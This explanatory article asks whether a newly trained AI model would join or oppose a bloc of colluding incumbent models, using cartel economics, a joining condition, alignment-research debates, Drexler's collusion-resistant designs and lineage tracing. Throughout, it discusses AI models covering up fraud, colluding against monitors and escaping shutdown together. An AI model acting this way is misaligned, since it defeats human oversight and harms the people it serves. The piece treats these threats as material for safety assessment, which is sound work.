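# Whether newly trained AI models would join a bloc of existing models or oppose it

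## How new models are made, and what joining a bloc would mean

A general-purpose AI model is a program trained on huge amounts of text, and often images and sound, to do many kinds of work, such as answering questions, writing software and carrying out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Several companies and institutes make these models and regularly release new ones. Researchers who study the risks of AI have asked what would happen if models from different makers began to act together against people's interests. Part of the answer depends on new models, since a model trained after such a group had formed might join it or oppose it.

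Suppose that five models from five developers are in wide use. They write code for banks, manage servers and check one another's work. A sixth developer then releases a model, and people hope that it will act as a check on the other five by competing with them for work or by reporting them if they start to conceal things from their users. *Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, expresses a more general form of this hope. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a blog post written in response, summarises the book as saying that a variety of AIs should let people recreate the checks and balances of the US constitution. The post also discusses the concern that the AIs might keep one another in check and still face humans as a single unchecked government. If Anyone Builds It's *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* describes the plan more critically,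 saying that developers who cannot make AIs want good things for people would "make a bunch of AIs and pit them against each other".

The hope depends on the sixth model being independent of the other five. Suppose, for illustration, that each model has a one-in-ten chance of having a disposition to join the group. A disposition is a stable tendency to choose one kind of action over another across many situations. If the six models acquired their dispositions separately, the sixth still has a one-in-ten chance of joining even if the other five would. If all six got their dispositions from one source, the sixth is certain to join whenever the others would. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases, depending largely on how their developers made them.

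### From text to assistant

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages in which developers build a model. They start with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The strength of a connection is called its weight. Training changes the weights, and copying a model means copying its weights.

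In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, many of them from the internet. For text, the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is the base model, which can continue almost any text in almost any voice but has no settled character yet. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article on telling AI agents apart, describes a model at this point as having no particular goal, except perhaps predicting the next token.

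Post-training turns the base model into an assistant with a particular character. Supervised fine-tuning works like pretraining, but on a much smaller and better chosen set of texts, each pairing a request with a good answer. In preference training, a person or a model marks the better of two answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the weights to make answers like it more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, each attempt is scored, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. The score may reflect what people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers combine these methods in what *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) calls "increasingly elaborate training pipelines". Makers of leading coding models also add a midtraining stage between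 pretraining and post-training, with hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and records of agents at work, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026).

These methods shape a model's dispositions only indirectly. The developer rewards some outputs and penalises others, and the model generalises from those cases to new ones. Arbel and colleagues compare this to house-training a puppy, which may learn not to urinate in the living room but still treat the bedroom as allowed. They add that long training on problems with checkable answers seems to make models both able and inclined to pursue goals. A model could therefore develop a tendency to side with other models without anyone having trained it to do so.

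Few developers publish the whole process, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for the larger of the two sizes. The team pretrained the model on 5.5 trillion tokens, then did two midtraining runs in parallel, each on 100 billion tokens, and merged their weights. It then trained the merged model on another 100 billion tokens to accustom it to long documents. These stages took about 47 days. Post-training, which used examples, preference comparisons and reinforcement learning, took about nine more, so the phase that shaped the assistant's character took roughly a sixth of the total time.

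### Where an older model comes in

Each stage needs text, answers or scores, and older models now supply much of each. A model's lineage is the record of the models, data and weights it was made from. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 kinds of link that a lineage can contain, from training data to the models that run alongside a finished system. Five roles matter most for what a new model might inherit.

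Older models can write some of the text that a new model learns from. Their output ends up on public web pages, which the next developer collects for pretraining, sometimes without meaning to. Hong and colleagues cite the case of Anthropic's Claude 4, which reproduced falsehoods that Claude 3 had generated. Anthropic traced them to Claude 3 text that it had accidentally scraped from the web. Other developers deliberately train on text written by models, which is called synthetic data. The Olmo team used the earlier Olmo 2 to generate some of it, including quizzes, debates and film scenes based on passages from scientific papers. Models also rewrite or filter human text for training. A model that only filters adds no words of its own, but it still determines which text the new model learns from.

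An existing model can act as a teacher for a new one. In distillation, a student model is trained on the teacher's finished answers or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) distinguishes two ways of putting a model's text into post-training. In one, a stronger model writes a long chain of reasoning to answer an existing question. In the other, a model uses existing data as seeds to generate new questions and answers together. Distillation is cheap, and Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones for customers, though some have distilled a competitor's model without permission.

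Developers often use an older model as a grader when preference training or reinforcement learning needs millions of judgements. The grader's preferences influence the new model even if it never sees the grader's text, because they determine which behaviour is rewarded. One older model can have several of these roles at once. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, both generated answers for Olmo 3's preference training and judged attempts in its reinforcement learning.

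An existing model can supply the starting weights for a new one. A developer takes a finished model and trains it further, or averages its weights with those of another, instead of beginning with an untrained network. The new model then starts with everything the old one had, and later training removes only what it changes.

Finally, an older model can be a research assistant that writes training code, runs trial experiments or helps to choose between two recipes. Adhikesaven and colleagues call a link direct if it affects the new model's weights or training data, and indirect if it only affects the developers' decisions, as evaluations and trial runs do. There is little evidence about the research assistant role. Hong and colleagues left model-written training code out of their 13 kinds of link because they saw no substantial evidence that it changes what the finished model does, though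 they said it might. Leaving it out will be harder to justify as models do more of the research.

### Blocs, incumbents and entrants

A bloc is a group of AI models or agents that act together for their own advantage, at the expense of those outside the group, including humans. An agent is a model equipped with tools, such as a web browser, and set to pursue a goal. The nearest established term is collusion, which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines as secret collaboration between agents that gets around the rules or aims of a system's designer and benefits the colluding parties at the expense of others. A bloc need not be secret. Like collusion, it can be tacit, with members coordinating by watching and imitating one another, so finding no messages between them does not rule out a bloc. "Advantage" here means only that the members behave as if they were pursuing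 goals that the bloc serves, and implies nothing about feelings or consciousness.

An incumbent is a model already in wide use when a new one is trained. An entrant is a newly trained model that could join a bloc, stay out of it or oppose it. Nobody has documented a lasting bloc of models from several developers, so any forecast of how an entrant would treat one has to be inferred from smaller and more artificial cases.

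An entrant joins the bloc by acting with it, which includes covering for it. An entrant with goals of its own would have reason to join if it expected to gain more inside the bloc than outside. An entrant opposes the bloc by acting against it, for instance by reporting it, refusing its requests or undoing its work. An entrant that does neither stays out, but what counts as staying out depends on its job. A translation model that never mentions what the incumbents are doing has stayed out, but a model employed to audit them helps the bloc if it doesn't report what it sees. People who hope the sixth model will be a check on the five incumbents need it to oppose them, and would be almost as disappointed if it stayed out as if it joined. Even an entrant that opposes the bloc may not be loyal to humans, since it might want to take the bloc's place.

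### Resemblance, care and taking sides

A model joins a bloc if it takes other models' side against humans when the two conflict. Discussions of whether AIs would "stick together" tend to confuse this with two other properties. A model may resemble other models, giving similar answers and making similar mistakes. It may also care about them, which in behavioural terms means giving weight to what happens to them, for example by trying to prevent their deletion.

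A chess program playing against a copy of itself is identical to its opponent but still plays to win. It neither cares about the copy nor sides with it. A model could also care about another model without siding with it. For example, it might object when an engineer proposes to delete the other model for no good reason, but tell the same engineer at once when that model falsifies a test result.

AIs can take the same side without liking each other or sharing a design. A trading agent and a compliance agent from different firms might both gain from hiding a loss, one to protect its score and the other to avoid a failed audit. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes a more extreme case, in which AIs far more capable than people have conflicting goals and are supervised in a way that stops them from openly striking a deal. All of them would do better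 by conspiring, and because each can predict how the others reason, they could keep to a bargain without ever stating it. The argument assumes that the AIs can predict each other, which would require them to think somewhat alike even if they want different things. Still, it shows why a new model isn't necessarily safe just because its goals are unusual.

The distinction matters when interpreting experiments. If a model gives high marks to text like its own, the result may show resemblance or mild favouritism without showing whether the model would deceive a person to help another model.

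### A new model or another copy

Much of the available evidence concerns copies, because the easiest way to study a group of AIs is to run one model several times. A copy is another running process, or instance, with the same weights. An entrant has its own weights, produced by a separate training run. This difference matters a great deal here because a copy starts with whatever dispositions the original's weights contain, while researchers have to find out how far an entrant shares them.

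Even copies of the same model can behave differently or become rivals. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, points out that the weights behind the polite assistant Claude could equally support a sneaky character, whom it names Fraud. Arbel and colleagues note that whoever copies an agent must choose whether to copy the weights alone, the weights with their standing instructions, or the whole conversation so far. A copy is a partner if the agent's goal is for a task to get done, but a rival if the goal is for the agent itself to do it. Similarly, a climber who wants to reach the top of Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend gets there.

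Where "the same model" ends is partly a matter of definition. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, set out five candidates for what a model's "I" might refer to, each with its own test of sameness. The tests sort copies and new models differently:

| Test of sameness | Another copy | Next version in the same family | Another developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Same | Different | Different |
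| Same running process | Different | Different | Different |
| Same model family | Same | Same | Different |
| Same goal | Same, if it pursues that goal | Same, if it pursues that goal | Same, if it pursues that goal |
| Same preferences | Same, if it has them | Same, if it has them | Same, if it has them |

A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a name and usually much of their training. Every entrant is a stranger to every incumbent if models are compared by weights, but even a competitor's model could count as an incumbent's own kind if they are compared by goals or preferences. Many cases fall between a copy and a stranger, such as a model built on an incumbent's weights, the next version in a family, or a student distilled from another company's model. Evidence from copies applies most directly to models that are nearly copies and becomes weaker for models closer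 to strangers, as the sixth model in the opening example is supposed to be.

To judge which way a particular entrant would go, an assessor can proceed as follows:

1. Work out what the entrant would gain or lose by joining, staying out or opposing.
2. Trace its lineage, including the models that taught it and graded it.
3. Establish which dispositions it inherited from those models, and which from the text and methods that developers have in common.
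4. Test how it treats other models, and what it does on entering a group that is already breaking the rules.
5. Calculate how closely its choices follow those of the incumbents, and from that how much one more model changes.

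## Reasons a new model would join or stay out

A new model's choice resembles one that economists have long studied, a firm's decision whether to join a cartel. Firms in a cartel agree to produce less so that the price of their product rises. A firm outside the cartel sells at the same high price without cutting its own output, so it earns more than a member does. The economist George Stigler remarked in 1950 that anyone organising a merger to raise prices could expect almost every encouragement from other firms "except participation". A new model could similarly benefit from what a bloc does and leave the risks to the members.

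d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, worked out when an outsider would join all the same. In their model, a number of identical firms make the same product, and some of them form a cartel that sets the price. The other firms take that price as given and expand their output until one more unit would cost more to make than it sells for. An outsider always earns more than a member, and every member earns more each time the cartel grows. The cartel therefore always wants recruits, while outsiders have a reason to hold back.

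An outsider that compares its profit with a member's present profit is making the wrong comparison, because its own joining would push the price up further. If πd(k) is the profit of a member in a cartel of k firms, and πc(k) is the profit of an outsider facing that cartel, the outsider gains by joining only if

πd(k + 1) > πc(k)

d'Aspremont and colleagues call a cartel externally stable if no outsider meets this condition, and internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving. They proved that a cartel with both properties always exists when the number of firms is finite. If there are so many firms that no single one affects the price, no cartel is stable, because a member that leaves loses nothing by it.

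In one of their examples, a firm's costs are half the square of its output, and demand falls linearly as the price rises. The only stable cartel in any such industry with more than three firms has exactly three members. The table shows this example for six firms, the number of models in the opening scenario, with profits multiplied by 1,000.

| Firms in the cartel | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider | What an outsider would earn by joining | Does it join? |
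|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 127 | 129 | Yes |
| 2 | 129 | 132 | 133 | Yes |
| 3 | 133 | 142 | 141 | No |
| 4 | 141 | 158 | 151 | No |
| 5 | 151 | 183 | 167 | No |

With five firms in the cartel, the sixth earns 183 outside and would earn 167 inside. Joining would cost it 16 and raise the five members' combined profits by 77, so they could easily afford to pay it to join. The model rules out such payments, so the sixth firm stays out. Each of the five would also earn more by leaving, 158 instead of 151.

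d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz (1986), in *On the Stability of Collusion*, extended the test to any division of decision-makers into groups. They call a division individually stable if nobody would gain by moving alone to another group or by leaving to act independently. In one example, identical firms with no production costs share a monopoly's profit equally, which gives each of six firms 1/24. If one leaves and competes with the other five, it earns 1/9, because it keeps a whole competitor's profit while the five have to split theirs. The test considers one mover at a time. It can miss two entrants that would each stay out alone but would join together, a case that belongs with the later calculation for several entrants.

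A cartel's high price benefits every seller, including those outside the cartel, but a bloc of AI models could keep its gains to itself or punish outsiders, for instance by refusing an entrant access to servers that its members manage. The firms in the cartel model seek only their own profit and cannot report the cartel to anyone, whereas an AI model might give weight to what happens to others and might be able to report the bloc.

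### A simple joining condition

The same comparison can cover a new model that cares about the bloc's members. The condition below is an illustration with invented numbers.

Let G be what the whole bloc gains with the entrant as a member, and H what it gains without the entrant. As a member, the entrant receives a share x of G. Outside, it gets an amount y from the better of its two other options, staying out or opposing. Finally, v is the fraction of the other members' gains that the entrant counts as its own. An entrant with v = 0 is indifferent to the other members, and one with v = 1 values their gains as much as its own. A negative v would mean that it treats their gains as losses. The entrant joins if

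xG + v(1 − x)G > y + vH

The left side adds the entrant's own share to the value it places on what the other members receive. The right side adds what the entrant would get outside the bloc to the value it places on what the bloc achieves without it. If the outcome is uncertain, G and H are averages, so an even chance of gaining 200 or nothing counts as 100.

Suppose G is 100, H is 60, x is 0.1 and y is 20. Inside the bloc, the entrant gets 10 and the others get 90. Outside it, the entrant gets 20 and the others get 60. By joining, the entrant gives up 10 and the others gain 30, so it joins if v is greater than one third.

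If H rises to 80 and the other numbers stay the same, the entrant still loses 10 by joining, but the others now gain only 10. Even an entrant with v = 1 counts a total of 100 either way and is indifferent. Such an entrant could share the bloc's aims completely and still have no reason to join, because the bloc does nearly as well without it and the entrant can achieve as much by working separately.

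When v is 1, the condition reduces to G > H + y. An entrant that shares the bloc's values has no dispute with it over who gets what, but its membership must still add more to the bloc than the entrant could obtain alone.

The same limit applies to an entrant that does not care about the bloc, if the two can bargain over the entrant's share. In the first example, the bloc could offer it 30 instead of 10. The entrant would prefer that to the 20 it gets outside, and the other members would keep 70, more than the 60 they would have without it. In the second example, any offer above 20 would leave the members with less than the 80 they already have. A larger share can therefore recruit an entrant, as friendliness can, but both work only if its membership adds enough value to the bloc.

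The value of membership depends heavily on the entrant's job. A bloc that is falsifying company accounts gains little from a translation model. If the entrant is the auditing model that would otherwise report the fraud, H may be close to zero. With the other numbers unchanged, the auditing model joins once v is greater than one ninth, so a slight inclination to side with the other models would be enough to recruit the model the bloc needs most.

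### Whether new models would share the incumbents' aims

In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AI systems will probably be similarly aligned, meaning that they will be similar in how far they pursue what people want from them. If so, a new model would tend to share the existing models' aims.

Hubinger's first reason is cost. Training a leading system takes far more computing power than running it, so most organisations will use copies of an existing system or fine-tune one. He expects fine-tuning to leave the system's underlying aims mostly intact. An organisation that does train its own system will use a training method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers who are more willing to experiment will arrive later, when their systems will be weak compared with the best.

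He also expects older systems to help build newer ones. An aligned system that does competent alignment research should produce an aligned successor, but a deceptive one could steer its successor towards its own goals. This part of the argument has held up well, since older models already have many roles in training new ones.

Hubinger concluded that aligned and misaligned systems are unlikely to coexist. People would then rarely have good AIs as allies against bad ones. They might also get no early warning of deception, since misaligned systems with the same goals could all wait and then act together.

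While five existing models behave well, their similarity to a sixth is reassuring because it suggests that the sixth will behave well too. If the five form a bloc, that is evidence that their shared training methods produce models willing to join one. The sixth model was probably trained in much the same way, so it is less likely to act as a check on the others.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that calling systems "alike" means little without saying in what way. He expected them to use similar learning algorithms but very different fine-tuning data, since a chatbot and a program that predicts protein shapes have different jobs, and he thought alignment depends a good deal on fine-tuning. He still expected systems to end up similarly aligned, but because people would work to make them safe rather than because their algorithms were similar.

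Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning mainly specifies which task it should do. If so, an assessor can learn most of what matters about a new model from the model it was built on. Shah's view implies that two models with the same origin could differ in whether they would join a bloc. Experiments can settle this for particular models and kinds of fine-tuning, so neither view should serve as a general assumption.

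They also disagreed about whether misaligned systems would share the same wrong goal. Shah saw no reason why they should. Hubinger expected training to produce simple substitutes for the goals developers intended, and similar training to produce similar substitutes. For example, if two developers want satisfied customers and reward their models for high ratings, both models might pursue high ratings instead of satisfaction. But each model's goal may be high ratings for itself, and if customers compare the two, better ratings for one mean worse ratings for the other.

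Philosophers call such preferences indexical, because what they refer to depends on who holds them. The most important examples here are self-regarding preferences, which can make a copy a rival, as with the climber on Kilimanjaro. Shah gave them as a reason even identical systems could come into conflict, and added that humans are built very much alike but still fail to coordinate and settle their disputes. Hubinger accepted that AI systems would have some preferences of this kind, at least when they act for users who have them, but still expected copies to cooperate effectively.

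A commenter supported Hubinger by pointing out that fighter aircraft from the same period are much alike whichever country builds them. The comparison makes it more plausible that AI models will be similar in design, but it doesn't show that they would side with one another, since opposing countries in the Second World War fought with similar aircraft.

Likeness does not determine v in the joining condition. An entrant built exactly like the incumbents but concerned only with its own results has v = 0, and in the first example it would refuse a share worth 10 because it could have 20 outside. Likeness may still help the bloc, because a model can predict a near-copy of itself better than it can predict a dissimilar model, and so has better grounds for believing that the others will deliver what they promise. That makes an offer of a larger share more credible, even if the models don't care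 about one another.

### Whether unlike models would ally anyway

Several writers think that AIs with different goals would still combine against people. If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, compares AIs set to watch one another to a city of sociopaths that a few children nominally govern. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, which suits the children, who also own a chest of treasure and reward anyone who informs on a plot. The arrangement lasts only until the sociopaths can seize the chest.

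A reward for informers raises y, the amount an entrant can get outside the bloc. The reward has value only while people can pay it and the entrant expects them to. Once the bloc can take the treasure, y falls towards zero and the treasure becomes part of G. In the first example, an entirely selfish entrant stays out when y is 20 but joins for a share worth 10 if y drops to zero.

*If Anyone Builds It* adds that people might ask such AIs to help make a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, that reliably serves humanity. Because success would end the helpers' own chance of controlling the future, they would look hardest for ways to collude just as the work was nearly finished. The page also argues that a system of AI monitors is unlikely to escape this problem, since the monitors would have to be clever enough to see through the other AIs' tricks but not clever enough to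 be dangerous themselves.

This is a strong argument about selfish AIs that can overpower people. It applies less to models released before AIs reach that point, because people can still retrain them, reward them or switch them off. The analogy also makes every inhabitant of the city a sociopath, so it assumes that new models don't care about people, which is the assumption an assessor most needs to investigate. A new model that cares about people's welfare would still have a reason to stay out of the bloc, however large a share of the treasure it was offered.

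AIs with different long-term goals can have good reason to join a bloc, even one they expect to break up later. Although they are rivals for the same resources, they would be unable to ally only if every gain for one were an equal loss for the other. Suppose that people are about to switch off two misaligned AIs, which could escape together and then toss a coin for control. An AI that cares only about its own success would take the even chance, since the alternative is certain failure. It would refuse only if the other's victory were as bad for it as its own victory would be good, which is an unusual degree of hostility.

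Thane Ruthenis, whose case for alliances between AIs with conflicting goals came up earlier, gives a more ordinary reason for them than the AIs' ability to predict one another's reasoning. Powerful parties that distrust each other still tend to combine against weaker ones because they can negotiate with each other faster and more often. Ruthenis imagines a pre-industrial people visited by two rival industrial nations. The people's leader offers to help one nation trap the other. Before the leader meets them again, the two nations have met many times, the plan has leaked, and the intended victim has made a better offer. The two nations settle at the people's expense. AIs that could exchange thousands of messages while a supervisor read one would have a similar advantage.

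Ruthenis also suggests that such AIs could build a successor together and give it a weighted mixture of their goals, and that successor would divide the gains as agreed. Fast communication lets the members settle on a share x that the entrant will accept, and a jointly built successor makes it harder for them to go back on the deal. Neither idea requires the models to care about one another, so a test showing that an entrant has no fondness for other models would not rule out such an alliance.

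A commenter disputed the history, saying that the colonial powers mostly fought one another and that native peoples fared very differently depending on whom they allied with. The commenter thought the Cherokee did much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. This is a fair correction to the claim that the strong usually combine, but it is only slightly reassuring, because even the peoples who fared better lost most of what they had.

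Another commenter, approaching the problem as an engineer, pointed out that software services usually receive a request, answer it and then forget it. A model might check a hospital patient's treatment plan and, milliseconds later, the stability of a building, without knowing who sent either request. It would have no memory of past dealings and no time to bargain. A developer could build many services this way. The objection is much weaker for agents that work together on a long programming task and leave messages for one another, because they have time to bargain and a way to communicate.

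### Diversity and a coalition around people

The engineer Eric Drexler has argued for years that people can prevent collusion by design. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he proposes dividing large tasks among many specialised systems. Some compete to propose plans and others compete to find faults in them. People choose a plan with advice from these systems, specialised agents carry it out, and separate systems monitor the work. He lists six conditions that make collusion harder, which the table applies to a new model's decision.

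| Condition listed by Drexler | Likely effect on an entrant's decision |
|---|---|
| Collusion requires a large number of systems | Each member's share x is smaller |
| Collusion fails unless every system takes part | H falls towards zero, so the entrant's choice decides the outcome |
| The systems have different histories and opposed objectives | v is lower, and may be negative |
| Systems can communicate only through a few controlled channels | Members struggle to agree on x or to enforce it |
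| Each decision is a single move that others can barely observe | Members cannot reward loyalty or punish betrayal later |
| Systems lack common knowledge of their situation | The entrant cannot tell how large G is, or whether a bloc exists |

Drexler notes that most of these conditions are easy to meet, because developers already have reasons to want competing proposals, independent critics and limited communication. His case is persuasive for a group of systems that one organisation sets up and controls. But the sixth model in the opening scenario enters a market that nobody designed, where customers decide which models can talk to one another and what they remember.

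When collusion requires every system to take part, an unfriendly entrant can ruin it by reporting it, but a friendly entrant's membership becomes extremely valuable. This is why the auditing model needed a v of only one ninth, while the translation model's membership was worth almost nothing. Adding a critic whose refusal would stop a plot is therefore a good safeguard only if the critic's dispositions differ from those of the other models.

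Much of Drexler's proposal thus depends on diversity, which Hubinger expects to be scarce. A developer can easily give systems different roles, for example by telling one to write code and another to find faults in it. Giving them different histories is harder if they all learn from the same text and are graded by the same older models. Both arguments could be right, since developers may be able to build diverse systems but choose not to because copying is cheaper.

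Diversity could also give people allies. The commenter who disputed Ruthenis's history objected that the argument assumes every AI is misaligned. If some AIs are partly aligned, their concern for people gives them a common cause, much as democracy did for the Allies in the Second World War. The misaligned AIs might then form a rival coalition of convenience, like the Axis powers. A new model would then choose between two coalitions, rather than between a bloc and a group of defenceless humans.

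The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a related argument. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If a single one takes control, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many exist, about a tenth of them should be aligned and could act as advocates for humanity. People might then keep some influence as junior partners, as small states do in alliances. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that a long conflict between AIs could leave humanity as a civilian casualty.

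A coalition around people raises y because it can offer an entrant protection, resources and useful work. If the entrant values human welfare, y also includes having that concern met. Both effects are weak if the coalition is small, and the first aligned entrant may have no coalition to join.

The expectation that a tenth of the AIs will be on humanity's side also assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. If 20 AIs each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that none is aligned is about 12 per cent. If all 20 got their alignment from one source, that chance would be 90 per cent. The hope for a coalition around people therefore fails in the circumstances Hubinger predicts, and an assessor cannot rely on it without evidence about how the models came to be aligned or misaligned.

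### What to find out about a particular entrant

An assessor can begin with the new model's job, which is usually easier to establish than its values. The most important consideration is how much the bloc would lose if the model refused to cooperate. A bloc that was falsifying a company's accounts might need the cooperation of the only model that audits them. If three models already in the bloc audit the same accounts, recruiting a fourth adds little unless it would otherwise report what the others conceal.

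The assessor then needs to know what the new model could gain by staying outside the bloc. People may be able to reward it for reporting wrongdoing, but it must have reason to believe they can keep that promise. A model whose developer plans to replace it soon may have little to gain later from behaving well, at least if its goals extend beyond its time in use. What the bloc can offer depends partly on whether the models can exchange private messages, remember past dealings and check that others have kept their word.

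The weight v an entrant gives other models is harder to establish, and it may vary from model to model. An entrant might give up something for an exact copy, less for the next version in its family and nothing for a competitor's model. Researchers also need to measure its concern for people on the same scale, because a model that protects other AIs may protect people even more strongly. Experiments on how models treat each other can supply some of this evidence if a model has to give something up to help another. If an entrant repeatedly gives up 10 points so that another model can gain 30, it is acting as though v is at least one third.

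Such an experiment should also vary who benefits. Researchers can give the entrant either the goal of getting a task completed or the goal of completing that task itself. If the entrant helps a copy in the first case but obstructs the copy in the second, its preferences are self-regarding, and its similarity to the incumbents is poor evidence that it would side with them.

Finally, the entrant may not weigh gains and losses at all. Developers train models to cooperate on large programming projects, and a model with a strong habit of teamwork could join a bloc that offers it nothing. Researchers can test this by changing the payoffs. If the entrant joins just as often when it loses more by joining and helps the others less, the joining condition will predict its behaviour badly, and its training will predict it better than its incentives do.

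## Finding out what a new model was trained on

Older models can have written a new model's text, taught it, graded it, supplied its starting weights or helped with the research behind it. An assessor can trace most of these links with four questions:

1. Did the new model start from another model's weights?
2. Did it learn from another model's outputs or scores?
3. How much pretraining text did it share with the incumbents, and how much of that text did they write?
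4. Who designed its post-training?

The answers vary in quality, so an assessor should note what kind of evidence supports each one. An admission is a developer's own statement about its model, for example in a technical report. An allegation is a statement by someone else, often a competitor, that outsiders cannot check. A measurement is a result that anyone with the same files could reproduce. An admission is good evidence that a developer borrowed from a rival, because developers have little reason to claim this falsely. It is much weaker evidence that the developer borrowed nothing else, because developers can leave things out.

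### Starting weights

If both models' weights are public, anyone can compare them. Training normally starts from random weights, so two models trained separately will not match weight for weight, even if they have the same design and were trained on the same text. A close match almost certainly means that one model descends from the other or both descend from a third.

Comparing two models' weights can fail to show that one was built from the other, so a poor match is weaker evidence against descent than a good match is for it. Long further training moves the weights away from where they started, and merging blends them with another model's. A developer can also reorder the units within a layer, which hides the match from a simple comparison without changing the network's behaviour.

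A model's name, licence and published dimensions offer further clues to its origin. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a technical report by the American chipmaker Nvidia on one of its own models, lists a grader named Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM-2603. The name indicates that the grader has 235 billion weights and uses 22 billion of them for each token. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has the same figures, so Nvidia very probably built its grader from that model. The dimensions alone would be weaker evidence, because a developer can copy a published design and train it from scratch.

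None of these comparisons works on a model whose developer keeps the weights private. There the assessor depends on what the developer discloses.

### Outputs and scores from another model

Licences can reveal that a model was trained on the output of another model that its developer never dealt with directly. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on an Nvidia dataset of questions and worked answers, which Nvidia generated with Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. The dataset's terms require anyone who distributes a model trained on it to follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licences too. The paper's subtitle presents the model as "sovereign", but some of its training text came from Chinese models through an American company. A licence notice like this shows the link between the models, but not how many examples the developer used or how much they changed the new model.

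When documents don't cover a model's training data, researchers can study its answers. Sun, Yin and colleagues, in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), trained a classifier on text from five well-known assistants. It matched new answers to the right assistant about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. An assessor could use a similar classifier to see which incumbent a new model's answers most resemble. A strong resemblance suggests distillation, but both models may have picked up the same habits from a third.

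A simpler test is to ask the model who made it. If the sixth model in the opening scenario answers that it is Claude, its developer may have trained it on Claude's answers without removing the name. But people also post conversations with Claude on the web, and a model trained on enough of them may give the same answer.

If the developer has also released the base model, an assessor can test these explanations by giving it the start of a conversation in which a user asks an assistant its name, and counting how often it answers "Claude". If the base model gives that name as often as the finished assistant does, pretraining text is enough to explain it. If the name becomes common only after post-training, the post-training data is the more likely source.

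A model naming its own developer is very weak evidence of what it was trained on. The developer can delete a rival's name from the training data, or put its own name in the model's standing instructions. A joint September 2026 advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI on distillation by Chinese companies alleges that one of them, MiniMax, tried to make Anthropic's Claude Code treat itself as a MiniMax product. If that had worked, Claude might have passed for a MiniMax model.

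Tests on answers also assume that the answers come from the model under test. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models'. According to the report, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anyone testing Moonshot's Kimi model through that service might have found that its answers matched Claude's perfectly, yet learned nothing about how Moonshot trained Kimi. Testers can avoid this problem by running the published weights on their own computers.

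The company that runs the alleged teacher model has evidence that nobody else has, because it can see who sent requests and what they asked for. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had matched request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and had checked the timing of MiniMax's requests against that company's product plans. Records like these can show that a developer collected a model's outputs, but not, by themselves, which of its own models, if any, it trained on them.

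A developer's allegations can show how an older model was used to make a newer one. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which would make Claude a grader as well as a source of text. It later alleged that Alibaba used Claude to help build reinforcement learning tasks and to research network designs. If so, Claude also assisted with research for Alibaba's models, a role for which there is little other evidence.

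### How common borrowing is

Most of the large public figures are allegations by Anthropic. In February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba in a letter described in AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), and in September it published figures for further campaigns. The table breaks the figures down by company. The June figure comes from SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a companion to an American think tank's October 2026 report. The Zhipu and Xiaomi figures come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

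| Company accused | Exchanges alleged | Period | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not stated | February |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not stated | February |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not stated | February |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | June |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | September |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | September |
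| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | September |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | September |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | September |

The rows cover periods of different lengths, and the two for Alibaba overlap, so they shouldn't be added up. SCSP gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges for four firms and roughly 49,000 accounts. That total comes from Anthropic's February and June disclosures, and SCSP labels the counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified, so it is not separate confirmation.

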